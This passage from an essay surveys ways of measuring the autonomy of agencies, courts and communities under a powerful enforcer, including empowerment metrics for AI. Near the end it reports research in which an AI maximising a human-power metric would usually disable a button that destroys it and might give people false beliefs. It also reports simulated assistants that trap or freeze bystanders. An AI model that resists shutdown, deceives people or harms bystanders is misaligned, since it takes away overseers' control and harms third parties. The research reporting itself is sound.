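A much larger shift followed the 1976 election. The subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. According to the researchers' estimates, a drop this large should have drastically reduced the share of cases under the Truth in Lending Act.

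But the statistical analysis stopped in 1976, so it did not cover this shift. The FTC did not adjust smoothly, which led to the clash of 1979. Weingast and Moran explain the delay by the number of proceedings already under way, and perhaps by the stubbornness or short-sightedness of the new chairman, Michael Pertschuk. Both explanations are plausible, but they also give some support to the view that the agency had some autonomy. In the model, an agent that understands its enforcer and can adjust at once never provokes a veto. For about two years, the FTC either misjudged the subcommittee, could not change course quickly enough, or pursued aims that the subcommittee no longer shared. The clash is good evidence that Congress could stop the agency, but much weaker evidence that the agency had no aims of its own.

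### Moe's objection

In 1987 the political scientist Terry Moe published a critique of the "congressional dominance" theory, which explained agencies' behaviour by looking only at Congress. He had already raised a general objection to such theories in a 1985 article on the National Labor Relations Board. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on that article, he argued that a variety of forces influence agencies, and that models of a single one-way relationship leave the others out.

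This omission can be serious. In the model, take the agent that wants 45 under an enforcer whose ideal point is 40 and whose tolerance is 15. Suppose a change in public opinion lowers both the enforcer's ideal point and the agent's wish by 10. The agent moves from 45 to 35, and both policies are well within the range tolerated at the time. The agent that wants 80 moves from 55 to 45 because the limit has moved. Both agents' policies fall by 10 points along with the enforcer's ideal point, but only the second agent is constrained.

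Similarly, the consumer movement might have made both the subcommittee and the FTC more active. Presidents also nominate the commissioners, and courts affect what the agency can do. For example, a federal appeals court held that the FTC could make general rules, and Congress confirmed that power later, in 1975.

The influence could also have run from the agency to the politicians. Caughey and colleagues point out that when politicians change their minds, bureaucrats may have persuaded them, which would be a sign of considerable autonomy. Pertschuk's career shows how hard it is to tell who was leading. Before becoming chairman, he was chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and wrote much of the legislation that the FTC enforced. Weingast and Moran describe his appointment as the natural result of ten years of cooperation between the agency and its overseers.

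One of the paper's own figures makes the most obvious alternative explanation, a broad change in public opinion, less likely. Such a change should have moved the whole Senate, but the Senate's average rating was very stable for a decade, including the years when the FTC became more active. Any common cause would therefore have to be narrower, affecting the subcommittee and the agency but not most senators. This is possible, since senators who cared about consumer issues may have sought seats on the subcommittee.

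Moe's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that Congress alone controlled the FTC, but it does much less to weaken the claim that the subcommittee had some influence. Weingast later left open whether Congress dominated agencies or shared influence over them with others. *Bureaucratic Structure and Congressional Control*, by Shughart, Tollison and Goff, cites the FTC study and a second one, by Faith, Leavens and Tollison, as showing that the membership of oversight committees influences what agencies do. The objection also doesn't help those who inferred independence from the lack of hearings, because their evidence still fits both theories.

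Even without other influences, the method can miss submission. Caughey and colleagues note that such studies concentrate on publicly controversial issues and miss intimidation behind the scenes. If an agency had quietly abandoned a whole field of enforcement years before the data began, its caseload would not show the decision.

### Thirteen measures of judicial independence

Courts make the problem harder because judges and litigants help determine which conflicts an observer sees. Researchers have still tried to score judicial independence around the world, and *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence* (Ríos-Figueroa and Staton, 2012) compares thirteen of their measures. Three of these score formal protections, such as long terms of office and limits on how governments can remove judges. The other ten are meant to capture what happens in practice, using sources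 such as expert surveys, a survey of business executives and the US State Department's human rights reports.

Formal and actual judicial independence were weakly correlated at best, and some of the correlations were negative. By these measures, a country whose constitution protects its judges well is not much more likely to have independent judges.

The formal measures did not agree closely with one another either, unlike the indices of decentralisation that Schakel compared. The research teams had scored different rules, and countries do not seem to adopt protections for judges as a package. The same rule may encourage independence in one political setting and discourage it in another. Adding up rules, as the formal measures do, makes sense only if researchers know how each rule affects judges, and Ríos-Figueroa and Staton doubt that researchers know this.

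Ríos-Figueroa and Staton also repeated a study by La Porta and colleagues, which had found that countries with better formal protection for judges had stronger political rights. The original data covered 68 countries. When they used statistical estimates to fill in data for the missing countries, the effect fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

The measures of practice did better. They were all positively correlated with one another, and most were associated with economic development and political rights as theories of judicial independence predict. But the correlations varied widely, with 0.71 for one pair and 0.33 for another. When Ríos-Figueroa and Staton compared one widely used measure with the rest, every correlation was weaker in poorer countries than in richer ones, and one was negative. Several measures were also more likely to lack data on poorer countries.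 A researcher who checks a result against several measures may therefore be checking it mainly in countries where the measures agree.

Some measures of judicial independence also reflect other things. One combines the strength and impartiality of the legal system with how far people obey the law. Cuba scores relatively well on it because Cuban society is orderly, despite little evidence that its courts are independent. A dominant authority that frightened everyone into obedience could earn a high score in the same way.

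### Courts that choose their cases

Ríos-Figueroa and Staton distinguish two meanings of actual independence. A judge has *autonomy* if their decisions reflect their sincere view of the case and do not give way to improper pressure. This is narrower than substantive autonomy, which also requires the ability to carry out one's goals. A judge has *influence* if the outcome of a dispute follows the decision, even when the government would rather not comply. Influence requires autonomy, because otherwise the outcome would not depend on the judge's view, but a judge whose rulings the government ignores can still be autonomous.

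These definitions suggest checking whether judges decide as they think right and whether governments obey. A court can pass both checks by avoiding the cases the government cares strongly about. For example, two courts might each receive 100 disputes, including 20 that the government cares strongly about. The first court hears all 100 and decides each on its merits, and the government ignores five of the rulings. The second court refuses to hear the 20 sensitive disputes and decides the other 80 on their merits, and the government obeys every ruling.

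A researcher who studied only the decided cases would find that both courts always followed their own views, and that the government complied with 95 per cent of the first court's rulings and 100 per cent of the second's. The second court would look equally autonomous and more influential, even though fear of the government determined which cases it heard and it never required the government to do anything the government strongly opposed.

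The selection can begin before a case reaches a judge. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton quote the political scientist Beth Simmons's observation that people who expect to lose against the government may decide not to sue. Turnover among judges can also be misleading. Judges who are careful to please the government give it no reason to remove them, so their turnover will be low, and researchers often treat only high turnover as a sign that politicians are interfering.

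Dahl had found a similar flaw in a ranking of 34 American senators, which he and two colleagues based on votes from 1946 to 1954. They estimated each senator's influence by comparing how often the Senate passed bills the senator supported with how often it passed bills the senator opposed. A senator who had no position on anything and voted by guessing what the majority would do would rank at the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Observing what senators did before the vote would solve it in principle, but Dahl doubted that anyone could collect many such observations, even for a body as well documented as the Senate.

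The corresponding solution for courts is to collect detailed data on individual cases and estimate how far decisions respond to political pressure. When Ríos-Figueroa and Staton wrote, the broadest comparative collection of high-court decisions covered only eleven countries. They suggested that researchers look for effects of independence outside the courtroom in the meantime. One measure uses the share of a country's money that people hold in forms other than cash, assuming they do this only if they trust the law to protect their property from the state. This measure also reflects many things other than the courts, so Ríos-Figueroa and Staton would combine it with other evidence.

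A list of the policies that the ten communities adopted, like a list of decided cases, leaves out the proposals that people drafted and withdrew. An observer would want to see those too, and to know who withdrew them and why. In case 2, some of the communities that moved to D might have left records of such proposals, unless they were also afraid to write down their first choices.

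## Options open and options pursued

A withdrawn proposal shows that a community considered a policy it never adopted. To judge what the withdrawal means, an observer has to know whether the rules allowed the policy and whether it would have worked. People often fail to distinguish these questions when they say that a community "has" an option.

### Three sets of options

A community's *permitted* options are the ones the enforcer's rules do not forbid. Its *feasible* options, which make up its option set, are the ones that would succeed if tried, given its money and skills, its neighbours, and what the enforcer would really do. Its *pursued* options are the ones it does serious work on, for example by drafting a bill, setting money aside or starting a pilot project.

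An observer can find the permitted options in the rulebook and many of the pursued ones in archives and budgets. The feasible options are the hardest to list because nobody has tried most of them. The best evidence that an option is feasible usually comes from similar communities that tried it, or from examining closely what an attempt would require.

Where the sets differ, there are usually several possible explanations.

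| Mismatch | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Permitted but not feasible | The community lacks money or skill, or the enforcer has limits it has not published |
| Feasible but not pursued | Nobody wants the policy, nobody has thought of it, or people are afraid |
| Pursued but not feasible | The community has misjudged its position, or hopes to change the enforcer's mind |
| Feasible but not permitted | The enforcer misses some violations or tolerates them |

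Peru's regions were permitted on paper to levy taxes, but doing so was not feasible. The Federal Trade Commission pursued a rule on children's advertising that was not feasible either. Hardly any forbidden action would succeed under a superintelligent enforcer, so the mismatches that matter most in that case are permitted options that would fail and feasible options that nobody pursues.

If many permitted options would fail, the community's autonomy is partly nominal, but the enforcer may not be to blame. A poor community may be unable to afford a policy that nobody would stop. The way attempts fail can help identify the cause. Running out of money halfway through suggests poverty, unless the enforcer controls the money. A licence that never arrives suggests an unpublished rule.

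Feasible options that nobody pursues are harder to interpret, since every free community ignores most of what it could do. A town isn't oppressed just because it could build an opera house and doesn't. Which options communities neglect is more revealing than how many. In case 2 of the ten communities, all seven policies from A to G are permitted and feasible, but the communities have adopted only A to D. They have neglected the policies closest to H, which the enforcer bars. That is a good reason for suspicion, but case 3 has the same pattern because most communities there happen to like D.

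A record of pursuing an option can also mislead. Legislators sometimes try to please their voters by introducing bills they expect to fail. Work that requires spending money or losing political support is better evidence of a real goal than a speech or a motion.

### Counting options

The simplest way to compare two option sets is to count the options in each. Pattanaik and Xu, two economists, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to do this. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, consider rankings of sets by how much freedom of choice they offer. The axioms are:

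- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** all sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
- **Strict monotonicity:** two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these assumptions imply that sets must be ranked by the number of options they contain. The sets {A} and {C} offer equal freedom because neither contains a choice. Adding B to both keeps them equal, so {A, B} offers as much freedom as {B, C}. In the same way, {B} equals {D}, and adding C to both makes {B, C} equal to {C, D}. So {A, B} and {C, D} are equal, as are any other two pairs. Three options also offer more freedom than two. Since {A, B} offers more than {A}, adding C to both means that {A, B, C} offers more than {A, C}. Repeating these steps extends the result to sets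 of every size.

Pattanaik and Xu called counting options a "naive principle". Their theorem is as much a challenge as a recommendation, because anyone who finds counting too crude has to say which of its axioms is wrong.

A common complaint is that near-duplicate options inflate the count. Suppose one traveller can only take a train and another can only drive a blue car. By the first axiom, they are equally free. If both can then also drive a red car, the independence axiom implies they are still equally free. But a choice between a train and a car seems to offer more freedom than a choice between two cars that differ only in colour. Independence fails here because the value of a new option depends on what the traveller already had.

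If autonomy were judged by the number of options, an enforcer could easily make nominal autonomy look real. It could replace policies A to H with eight slightly different versions of D, and the count would still be eight.

Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a ranking that takes similarity into account. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, showed that this ranking also follows from three axioms. One is the earlier axiom about no-choice situations, but the other two refer to which options are similar. What counts as similar may depend on who decides. An enforcer might regard two religions as minor variants of one faith when their followers do not. Similarity also comes in degrees, so each of eight policies on a list may closely resemble the next even though the first and last have little in common.

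### Whether the value of options matters

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to counting for a different reason. If freedom is measured by counting options, a person with three options she considers terrible has as much freedom as a person with three excellent ones. Sen thought nobody could judge how much freedom people have without considering what they value. On this view, the axiom about no-choice situations is already a mistake, because being limited to a good option is not the same as being limited to an awful one.

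In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) compares three ways to treat preferences when ranking sets of options. If we know nothing about preferences, we can only count the options. If we use a single preference, a set is as good as its best option. If we allow for several possible preferences, we get a ranking that Foster calls effective freedom. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster, 2010) defines one set as offering more effective freedom than another if, for every preference the person might have, it contains an option that dominates everything in the other set.

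A single preference would be a poor test for nominal autonomy. By that test, a community that likes policy D best would lose nothing if the enforcer banned every other policy. An enforcer that shaped people's wishes could make any restriction look harmless.

Effective freedom is better in this respect because it includes preferences the community does not have now. If somebody might like H best, barring H reduces effective freedom even for a community happy with D. The ranking also handles near-duplicates well, since eight versions of D add nothing if they are equally good under every possible preference.

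But effective freedom often can't be used to rank two sets of options. Someone who likes A best is better off with {A, B} than with {C, D, E}, and someone who likes C best is better off with {C, D, E}, so neither set offers more effective freedom. Someone also has to choose which possible preferences to include, and if they leave out people who might want H, the ban on H won't affect the results.

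In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter defended measuring overall freedom without weighting options by their value. He argued that freedom is valuable apart from the particular things it allows us to do, partly because we do not know what we will want later or what will turn out to be good. A measure that includes only options we already value leaves out this value. If we weight every option by its value, then calling someone freer just means that they have better options, and the concept of freedom adds nothing. For Carter, Sen's person with three terrible options is badly off but not necessarily less free.

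Carter also addressed the problem of near-duplicates by measuring the physical extent, in space and time, of the actions open to a person. Two cars of different colours allow almost the same movements, so the second car adds very little, while a train adds more.

Carter's method considers combinations of actions as well as single ones, which makes it useful for analysing threats. A robber who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep either one, but not both. Similarly, if the enforcer will cut the budget of any community that adopts E, a community can adopt E or keep its budget, but not both. This is a good way to describe a policy that succeeds but is punished afterwards, which otherwise seems both feasible and infeasible.

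The philosopher Charles Taylor had earlier raised a difficulty for any purely quantitative approach. Communist Albania banned religion but had few traffic lights, whereas lights in London stop people many times a day. If we add up restricted movements, Albania might be the freer country. A defender of Carter can reply that a traffic light delays a journey by a minute, while a state that bans religion has to close buildings, break up meetings and imprison people. This reply is convincing for Albania but less so for an enforcer that could end a small religion with a few discreet interventions, because the physical extent of what it prevented might be tiny.

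One advantage of Carter's approach here is that an enforcer cannot improve the result by changing what people value, since the approach does not use anyone's values. But it would not detect the fear in case 2. The enforcer there would not have stopped or punished anyone for adopting E, F or G, so the frightened communities still have every action and combination of actions they would have had without the fear.

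A similar problem arises with weakness of will. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) describes two people with identical options. Regina reliably does what she decides to do, while Willy is almost always carried away by the urge of the moment. They are equally free on measures based on the number or quality of options. Some people will accept this, because nothing outside Willy stands in the way. Anyone who rejects it needs a measure based on how people behave as well as what they could do.

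### Empowerment

AI researchers developed a measure of control to give robots and simulated animals a general reason to prefer some situations to others, without designing a separate goal for every task. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) starts from the observation that players of the board game Othello do better, on average, when they have more moves available. But counting moves is too simple, because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results.

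Their solution treats an agent's actions as a message and the later state of its sensors as the signal that arrives. The *mutual information* between them is the number of bits that the signal reveals, on average, about which actions the agent took. It depends on how the agent chooses its actions. *Empowerment* is the highest value it can reach under any way of choosing them, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

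empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is a sequence of actions, *S* is the sensors' state after the last action, and *p*(*a*) is the probability that the agent chooses the sequence *a*.

If each action always has the same result, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states it can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*. A community that can bring about any of eight policies has 3 bits of empowerment, and one that can bring about seven has 2.81. Unreliable actions reduce the figure. An agent with two actions and two possible results has 1 bit if each action always produces a different result from the other, but only 0.53 bits if each produces the other action's result 10 per cent of the time. If the results are equally likely whatever the agent does, its empowerment is zero.

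Empowerment automatically counts some duplicate actions as one. Turning a page with the left hand has the same effect on the book as turning it with the right, so the two actions count as one if the sensors register only the page. But empowerment doesn't merge duplicate ends, so eight versions of D would still give a community 3 bits if it could tell them apart.

The measure also requires agents to perceive what they control. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron fire. A neurosurgeon might see the neuron fire, but if the person never perceives any result, this ability does not add to their empowerment. Under this definition, an enforcer could reduce a community's empowerment just by concealing the results of its policies.

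The main drawback of using empowerment to detect fear is that it assumes an agent with "free will", who could choose any sequence of actions. Salge and colleagues state that the calculation considers only the agent's potential influence and ignores how the agent really behaves. A frightened community in case 2 therefore has the same 2.81 bits of empowerment as a fearless community in case 1, even if fear keeps it from pursuing its feasible options.

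### Counting the goals people could attain

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have proposed a metric that does include behaviour. They want AI systems to increase human power without having to know what any particular person wants. They introduced the metric in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and gave it a firmer mathematical basis in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

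The calculation starts with a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal, it estimates the probability that the person would attain it if they had it, with a discount for delay. This probability depends on what the AI system and other people do, and also on how the person would act in pursuit of that goal. If the probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, then:

power = log₂(*p*₁^ζ + *p*₂^ζ + … + *p*ₖ^ζ)

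The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1.

The 2026 paper derives this formula from seven axioms. Four of them require that power depends only on the probabilities and not on which goals they belong to, that it rises continuously with each probability, that goals with the same probability in two situations do not affect how the situations compare in power, and that adding an unattainable goal does not change power. Together these four imply that power depends on a sum with one term for each goal.

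The remaining three axioms determine the form of the formula. The first, a preference for reliability, requires power to rise when some probability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so a person who can choose between two certain results has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. The second requires rankings to stay the same when every goal is discounted by the same factor, which forces each term to be a probability raised to a power greater than 1. The third requires a person's power over two unrelated matters to be the sum of their power over each, which is why the formula uses a logarithm.

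The axioms do not fix the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can guarantee any one of *k* results scores log₂ *k*. If all *k* results are equally likely whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*, which is −log₂ *k* when ζ is 2.

Several of these axioms resemble those of Pattanaik and Xu, and the results agree in simple cases. If every goal is either certain or impossible, the formula ranks situations by the number of attainable goals. The metric is therefore open to the same objections as counting, for example that a terrible goal adds as much as an excellent one. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goals with many more variations than others can distort the result. They suggest an alternative that avoids having to list goals by treating every possible state of the world as one. But the result would then depend on how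 finely the model divided the world into states.

The table applies the metric to one of the ten communities, with ζ set to 2 and no discount for delay.

| What would happen if the community wanted each policy | Sum | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| It would get any policy from A to H | 8 | 3 |
| It would get any policy from A to G, but the enforcer bars H | 7 | 2.81 |
| It would get A to D, but would be too afraid to try E, F or G | 4 | 2 |
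| It would get A to D, and E, F or G with probability ½ | 4 + 3 × ¼ = 4.75 | 2.25 |

The enforcer bars only H in each of the last three rows, so empowerment would be 2.81 bits in all of them if the community could get any policy from A to G by trying. The new metric gives frightened communities lower scores because it uses a model of how people behave. If a community that wanted E would choose D out of fear, its probability of getting E is zero, even though nobody would have stopped it. In the third row, the ban on H lowers the score by 0.19 bits and fear lowers it by another 0.81.

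The metric also separates case 2 from case 3. A community in case 3 likes D, but if it came to want E it would get E, so it scores 2.81. However, the metric doesn't separate case 3 from case 4. A community in case 4 also scores 2.81, because the enforcer has changed the community's goal but not what would happen if it had a different one.

To calculate these scores, however, an observer must already know what a community at D would do if it wanted E, and the communities' choices do not reveal this. The metric defines the difference between fear and contentment exactly, but the observer needs other evidence to support the model of behaviour.

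Even an accurate score does not identify the cause of a loss. The probability of ½ in the last row could mean that a community would dare to try E only half the time, or that it would always try and the enforcer would stop half the attempts. Lack of skill would have the same effect, and so would bad advice that led the community to choose plans that fail.

### Promises, menus and buttons

Heitzig and Potham included a simple model of caution in their 2025 version of the metric. It assumes that people expect the AI system to take the worst action it has not bindingly ruled out. The metric then calculates what would actually happen if people acted on this expectation. Suppose an enforcer would allow E but has not committed to doing so. A community that wants E would expect to fail, see no advantage in trying, and adopt E only by chance or out of habit. Its measured power over E would therefore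 be low.

Heitzig and Potham made the assumption deliberately pessimistic to give AI systems a reason to make commitments, not because they considered it realistic. A binding promise to leave E, F and G alone could raise the frightened communities' scores even if the enforcer would have acted the same way without it. This fits case 2 well, since the communities' problem was that they did not trust the published rule to be complete. It is less clear what could bind an enforcer strong enough to break any promise, or how the communities would know it was bound.

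More awkwardly, including human error can make a shorter menu look better. Suppose a community is about 4.5 times as likely to choose the policy it wants as any particular wrong one. With four policies to choose from, it gets the right one 60 per cent of the time and has 0.52 bits of power. With eight, it succeeds 39 per cent of the time and has only 0.29 bits. An AI system that maximised this metric would therefore offer about four policies. That may be sensible if long menus really do overwhelm people. But an enforcer could justify removing half of a community's options just by assuming that its members choose badly, so outsiders would need to check that assumption before accepting the score.

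A high score does not show that people could get rid of the enforcer either. Heitzig and Potham analysed a simple case in which an AI system can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most parameter combinations they considered, the system would disable the destroy button, because its help adds to human power and destroying it would end that help permanently. It would usually leave the pause button working. They also expect such a system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped people attain more goals.

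Experimental evidence on the metric is limited. In a small simulated grid, a person could not reach a goal behind a locked door. A robot trained with the 2025 version of the metric was not told the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Maximising the metric can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a very simple setting, but the experiment did not test whether the metric can recognise fear, because the robot was given its model of human behaviour in advance.

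### Empowering one person at another's expense

The ten communities also share a world, so an enforcer that gives one of them more options may take options away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using three simulated agents: a user, an assistant that helps the user, and a bystander. The agents share a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever one of them succeeds.

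The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither took the bystander's empowerment into account. The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment over three steps at a time, and counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability.

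| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that tries to empower one person often disempowers a bystander, even when it has no reason to harm them. Among the assistants that maximised empowerment, the most capable did the least damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, and so gets in the bystander's way less often.

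The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects on the two types of assistant. The researchers think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to prevent them. The other type calculated the user's empowerment assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

In the worst layouts, the researchers found that bystanders had lost control in several ways. One assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the session. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user. In real communities, a survey of the people the enforcer helps most could therefore be very misleading.

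An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both agents' empowerment. The researchers tried this on another 110 layouts, in 106 of which an assistant maximising only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham go further by giving more weight to people with little power. Under the setting they prefer, no gain in power for someone who already has a choice between at least two options can make up for taking away another person's last such choice.

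The percentages in the bystander study measure how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much they lost. In three of the four settings, the empowerment-maximising assistant did not disempower the bystander in most layouts. The simulated bystanders followed fixed pathfinding rules and did not learn to avoid the assistant, so the study could not detect losses caused by fear.

The results also depend on the baseline. An assistant that acts at random will sometimes move a box and free a trapped bystander, so an assistant that leaves the box where it is has disempowered the bystander by comparison. If the baseline is having no assistant at all, the same assistant has had no effect on the bystander.

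## Diversity of outcomes

Measuring a community's options requires estimating what would happen if it wanted something else. The policies communities have chosen are easier to observe, and diversity among them may be evidence of freedom. Communities have different histories, beliefs and circumstances, so they probably have different aims, and their policies should differ too if they are free to pursue those aims. Nearly identical policies suggest that something may be holding them back.

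This inference assumes that aims differ on the matter in question and that any differences in policy are the communities' own doing. Either assumption can be wrong.

### Measuring diversity with entropy

A common measure of diversity is *Shannon entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in his theory of communication. Suppose you have to find out the policy of a randomly chosen community by asking yes-or-no questions. If every community has the same policy, you don't need to ask anything. If half have A and half have B, you need one question. Four equally common policies require two questions and eight require three, because each question can halve the number of possibilities.

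In general, learning that a community has a policy whose share is *p* gives you log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so rare policies are more informative than common ones. Entropy is the average over all the communities:

*H* = *p*₁ log₂(1/*p*₁) + *p*₂ log₂(1/*p*₂) + … + *p*ₖ log₂(1/*p*ₖ)

When the ten communities have no enforcer, policies A and G each have a share of 0.2 (2.32 bits), and the other six policies each have a share of 0.1 (3.32 bits). The entropy is therefore 2 × 0.2 × 2.32 + 6 × 0.1 × 3.32, or about 2.92 bits. Ten communities cannot divide evenly among eight policies, so this is the highest entropy they could have.

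| | Communities at A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | Entropy in bits | Number of equally common policies with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 2.92 | 7.6 |
| Case 1: only H barred | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 0 | 2.65 | 6.3 |
| Cases 2, 3 and 4 | 2, 1, 1, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.57 | 3.0 |

Entropy separates case 1 from the other three. But the communities make the same choices in those three, so neither entropy nor any other diversity index can distinguish fear from agreement.

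Small differences in entropy are also hard to interpret. If the community that wanted H in case 1 had moved to B instead of G, the entropy would have been 2.72 bits rather than 2.65, even though the enforcer would have restricted that community just as much.

### Independent agencies and the spread of federal money

In *Agency Structure and the Distribution of Federal Spending*, Anderson and Potoski (2016) used the spread of agencies' decisions to study agency independence. They counted the new grants, loans and other awards that 68 American federal agencies gave to each congressional district over ten Congresses, from 1983 to 2002.

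Each agency's independence score was based on data collected by the political scientist David Lewis. The score reflected, for example, whether a commission ran the agency, how far the agency was from the president in the hierarchy, whether the law limited who could lead it, and what share of its managers were political appointees. The National Science Foundation was among the most independent agencies and the Centers for Disease Control among the least.

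Independence could affect both how much an agency favours certain districts on average and how much its awards vary around that average. For example, two agencies might both give an average of 12 awards to districts where the incumbent faces a close election and 10 to safe districts. The first gives almost every safe district between 9 and 11, while the second gives some of them 2 and others 18. Both favour close races to the same extent, but the second agency's awards vary more around the average.

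Anderson and Potoski therefore used two equations. The first predicts the number of awards from the district's politics, the agency's independence, and other characteristics of the district such as income and unemployment. It includes interaction terms, which show whether a political advantage, such as having a committee chair as the local representative, matters less to an independent agency. The second equation concerns the gap between the predicted and actual numbers of awards. Leaving aside an error term, it is:

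variance of the gap = exp(ϑ + γ × independence)

If γ (gamma) is positive, independent agencies stray further from the prediction.

An increase of one standard deviation in independence raised the standard deviation of awards around the prediction from 69 to 103. Both figures are large because most agencies gave most districts nothing, while a few districts received many awards. Few of the interaction terms were statistically significant, and some of those had the unexpected sign. Independent agencies were therefore no less responsive to politicians than the others. Anderson and Potoski suggest that officials in independent agencies may find it useful to keep politicians satisfied and use their independence elsewhere.

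A researcher who looked only for resistance to politicians would have concluded that legal independence made little difference. The second equation detected a difference without information about what each agency wanted or which applicants deserved the money. Without that information, however, it can't distinguish between an agency pursuing its own goals, applying its expertise or being careless, and even an agency that handed out awards at random would look very independent.

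The finding is also less secure than the main figures suggest. Science grants, for example, go mostly to districts with research universities, which would increase the spread no matter who controlled the agency. To account for such differences, the researchers also compared each agency's awards to a district with its awards to the same district in other years of the decade. Independent agencies still varied more, but the result was barely statistically significant.

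Commissions, fixed terms and longer terms for leaders are supposed to protect an agency's independence, but when the researchers tested each feature separately, agencies that had it varied less than others, perhaps because their leadership was more stable. Anderson and Potoski accept that a free agency may choose from only a narrow part of its range, and they expect independence to produce more variety only on average, across many agencies. Low diversity in a single agency is therefore weak evidence that someone is controlling it.

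### The drinking age

In July 1984 the United States Congress made part of the states' federal highway money conditional on a minimum drinking age of 21. The law left the states' formal powers over alcohol unchanged, so a measure like the Regional Authority Index would not register the change. *National Minimum Drinking Age* (Lipford, 1984) found that 23 states complied that October and 27 did not. If we count only whether a state complied, the entropy of the outcomes is almost exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two options.

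States that refused would lose 5 per cent of certain highway funds in the 1987 fiscal year and 10 per cent in 1988. Over the two years, Texas stood to lose about $100 million and Vermont nearly $8 million. Congress later made the penalty permanent, and it has been 8 per cent under the U.S. Code since 2012.

South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, challenged the law and lost in the Supreme Court in 1987. According to the opinion reprinted in Teaching American History's *South Dakota v. Dole*, a financial inducement could be so coercive that it became compulsion, but this one was "relatively mild encouragement". The state argued that the law's success showed it was coercive, but the Court refused to infer coercion from success alone and held that the choice still belonged to the states "not merely in theory but in fact".

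By July 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21, so the entropy of state drinking ages was zero. Wyoming was the last state to comply. Its legislature defeated four bills before giving in, and the state lost $11.8 million in highway money in 1986 and 1987 (Schwebke, *Last Call*, 2025). The governor's spokesman complained of blackmail. The timing also suggests that money mattered, since states that complied could recover what the government had withheld in the first two years but not what it withheld after September 1988.

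Wyoming's resistance shows that a state could refuse for a while if it was willing to lose federal funds, and that federal pressure was part of the reason all the states ended up with the same drinking age. But Mike Sullivan, the governor at the time, believes Wyoming would eventually have raised its drinking age without that pressure. The funding condition may have affected when the last states changed their laws more than whether they did.

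### Medicaid expansion

Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, began in 1965 as a voluntary partnership between the federal government and the states. Every state had joined by 1982. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend Medicaid to all adults under 65 with incomes below 133 per cent of the federal poverty line. The federal government would pay the whole cost of covering newly eligible people until 2016, and at least 90 per cent after that. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including money for people it already covered.

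Twenty-six states challenged the act. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could offer states money to expand Medicaid, but that threatening to take away existing funds from states that declined was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (Teaching American History) compares the sums at stake with those in the drinking-age case. South Dakota had risked less than half of 1 per cent of its budget, whereas a state that refused to expand Medicaid risked more than 10 per cent. The existing programme was expected to cost the federal government about $3.3 trillion between 2010 and 2019.

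*NFIB v. Sebelius* was the first case in which a federal court found a threat to cut off funds coercive under the 1987 test, according to SCOTUSblog. Chief Justice Roberts did not say at what share of a state's budget, between half of 1 per cent and 10 per cent, pressure becomes compulsion. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) pointed out that few other federal programmes come close to the higher figure.

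Once states could refuse the Medicaid expansion without losing their existing funds, they made different choices. KFF's *5 Key Facts About Medicaid Expansion* (2025) counts 27 that adopted it in 2014 and 14 that did so later, for a total of 41 by April 2025, including the District of Columbia. Ten states had not adopted it.

| | Drinking age of 21 | Medicaid expansion |
|---|---|---|
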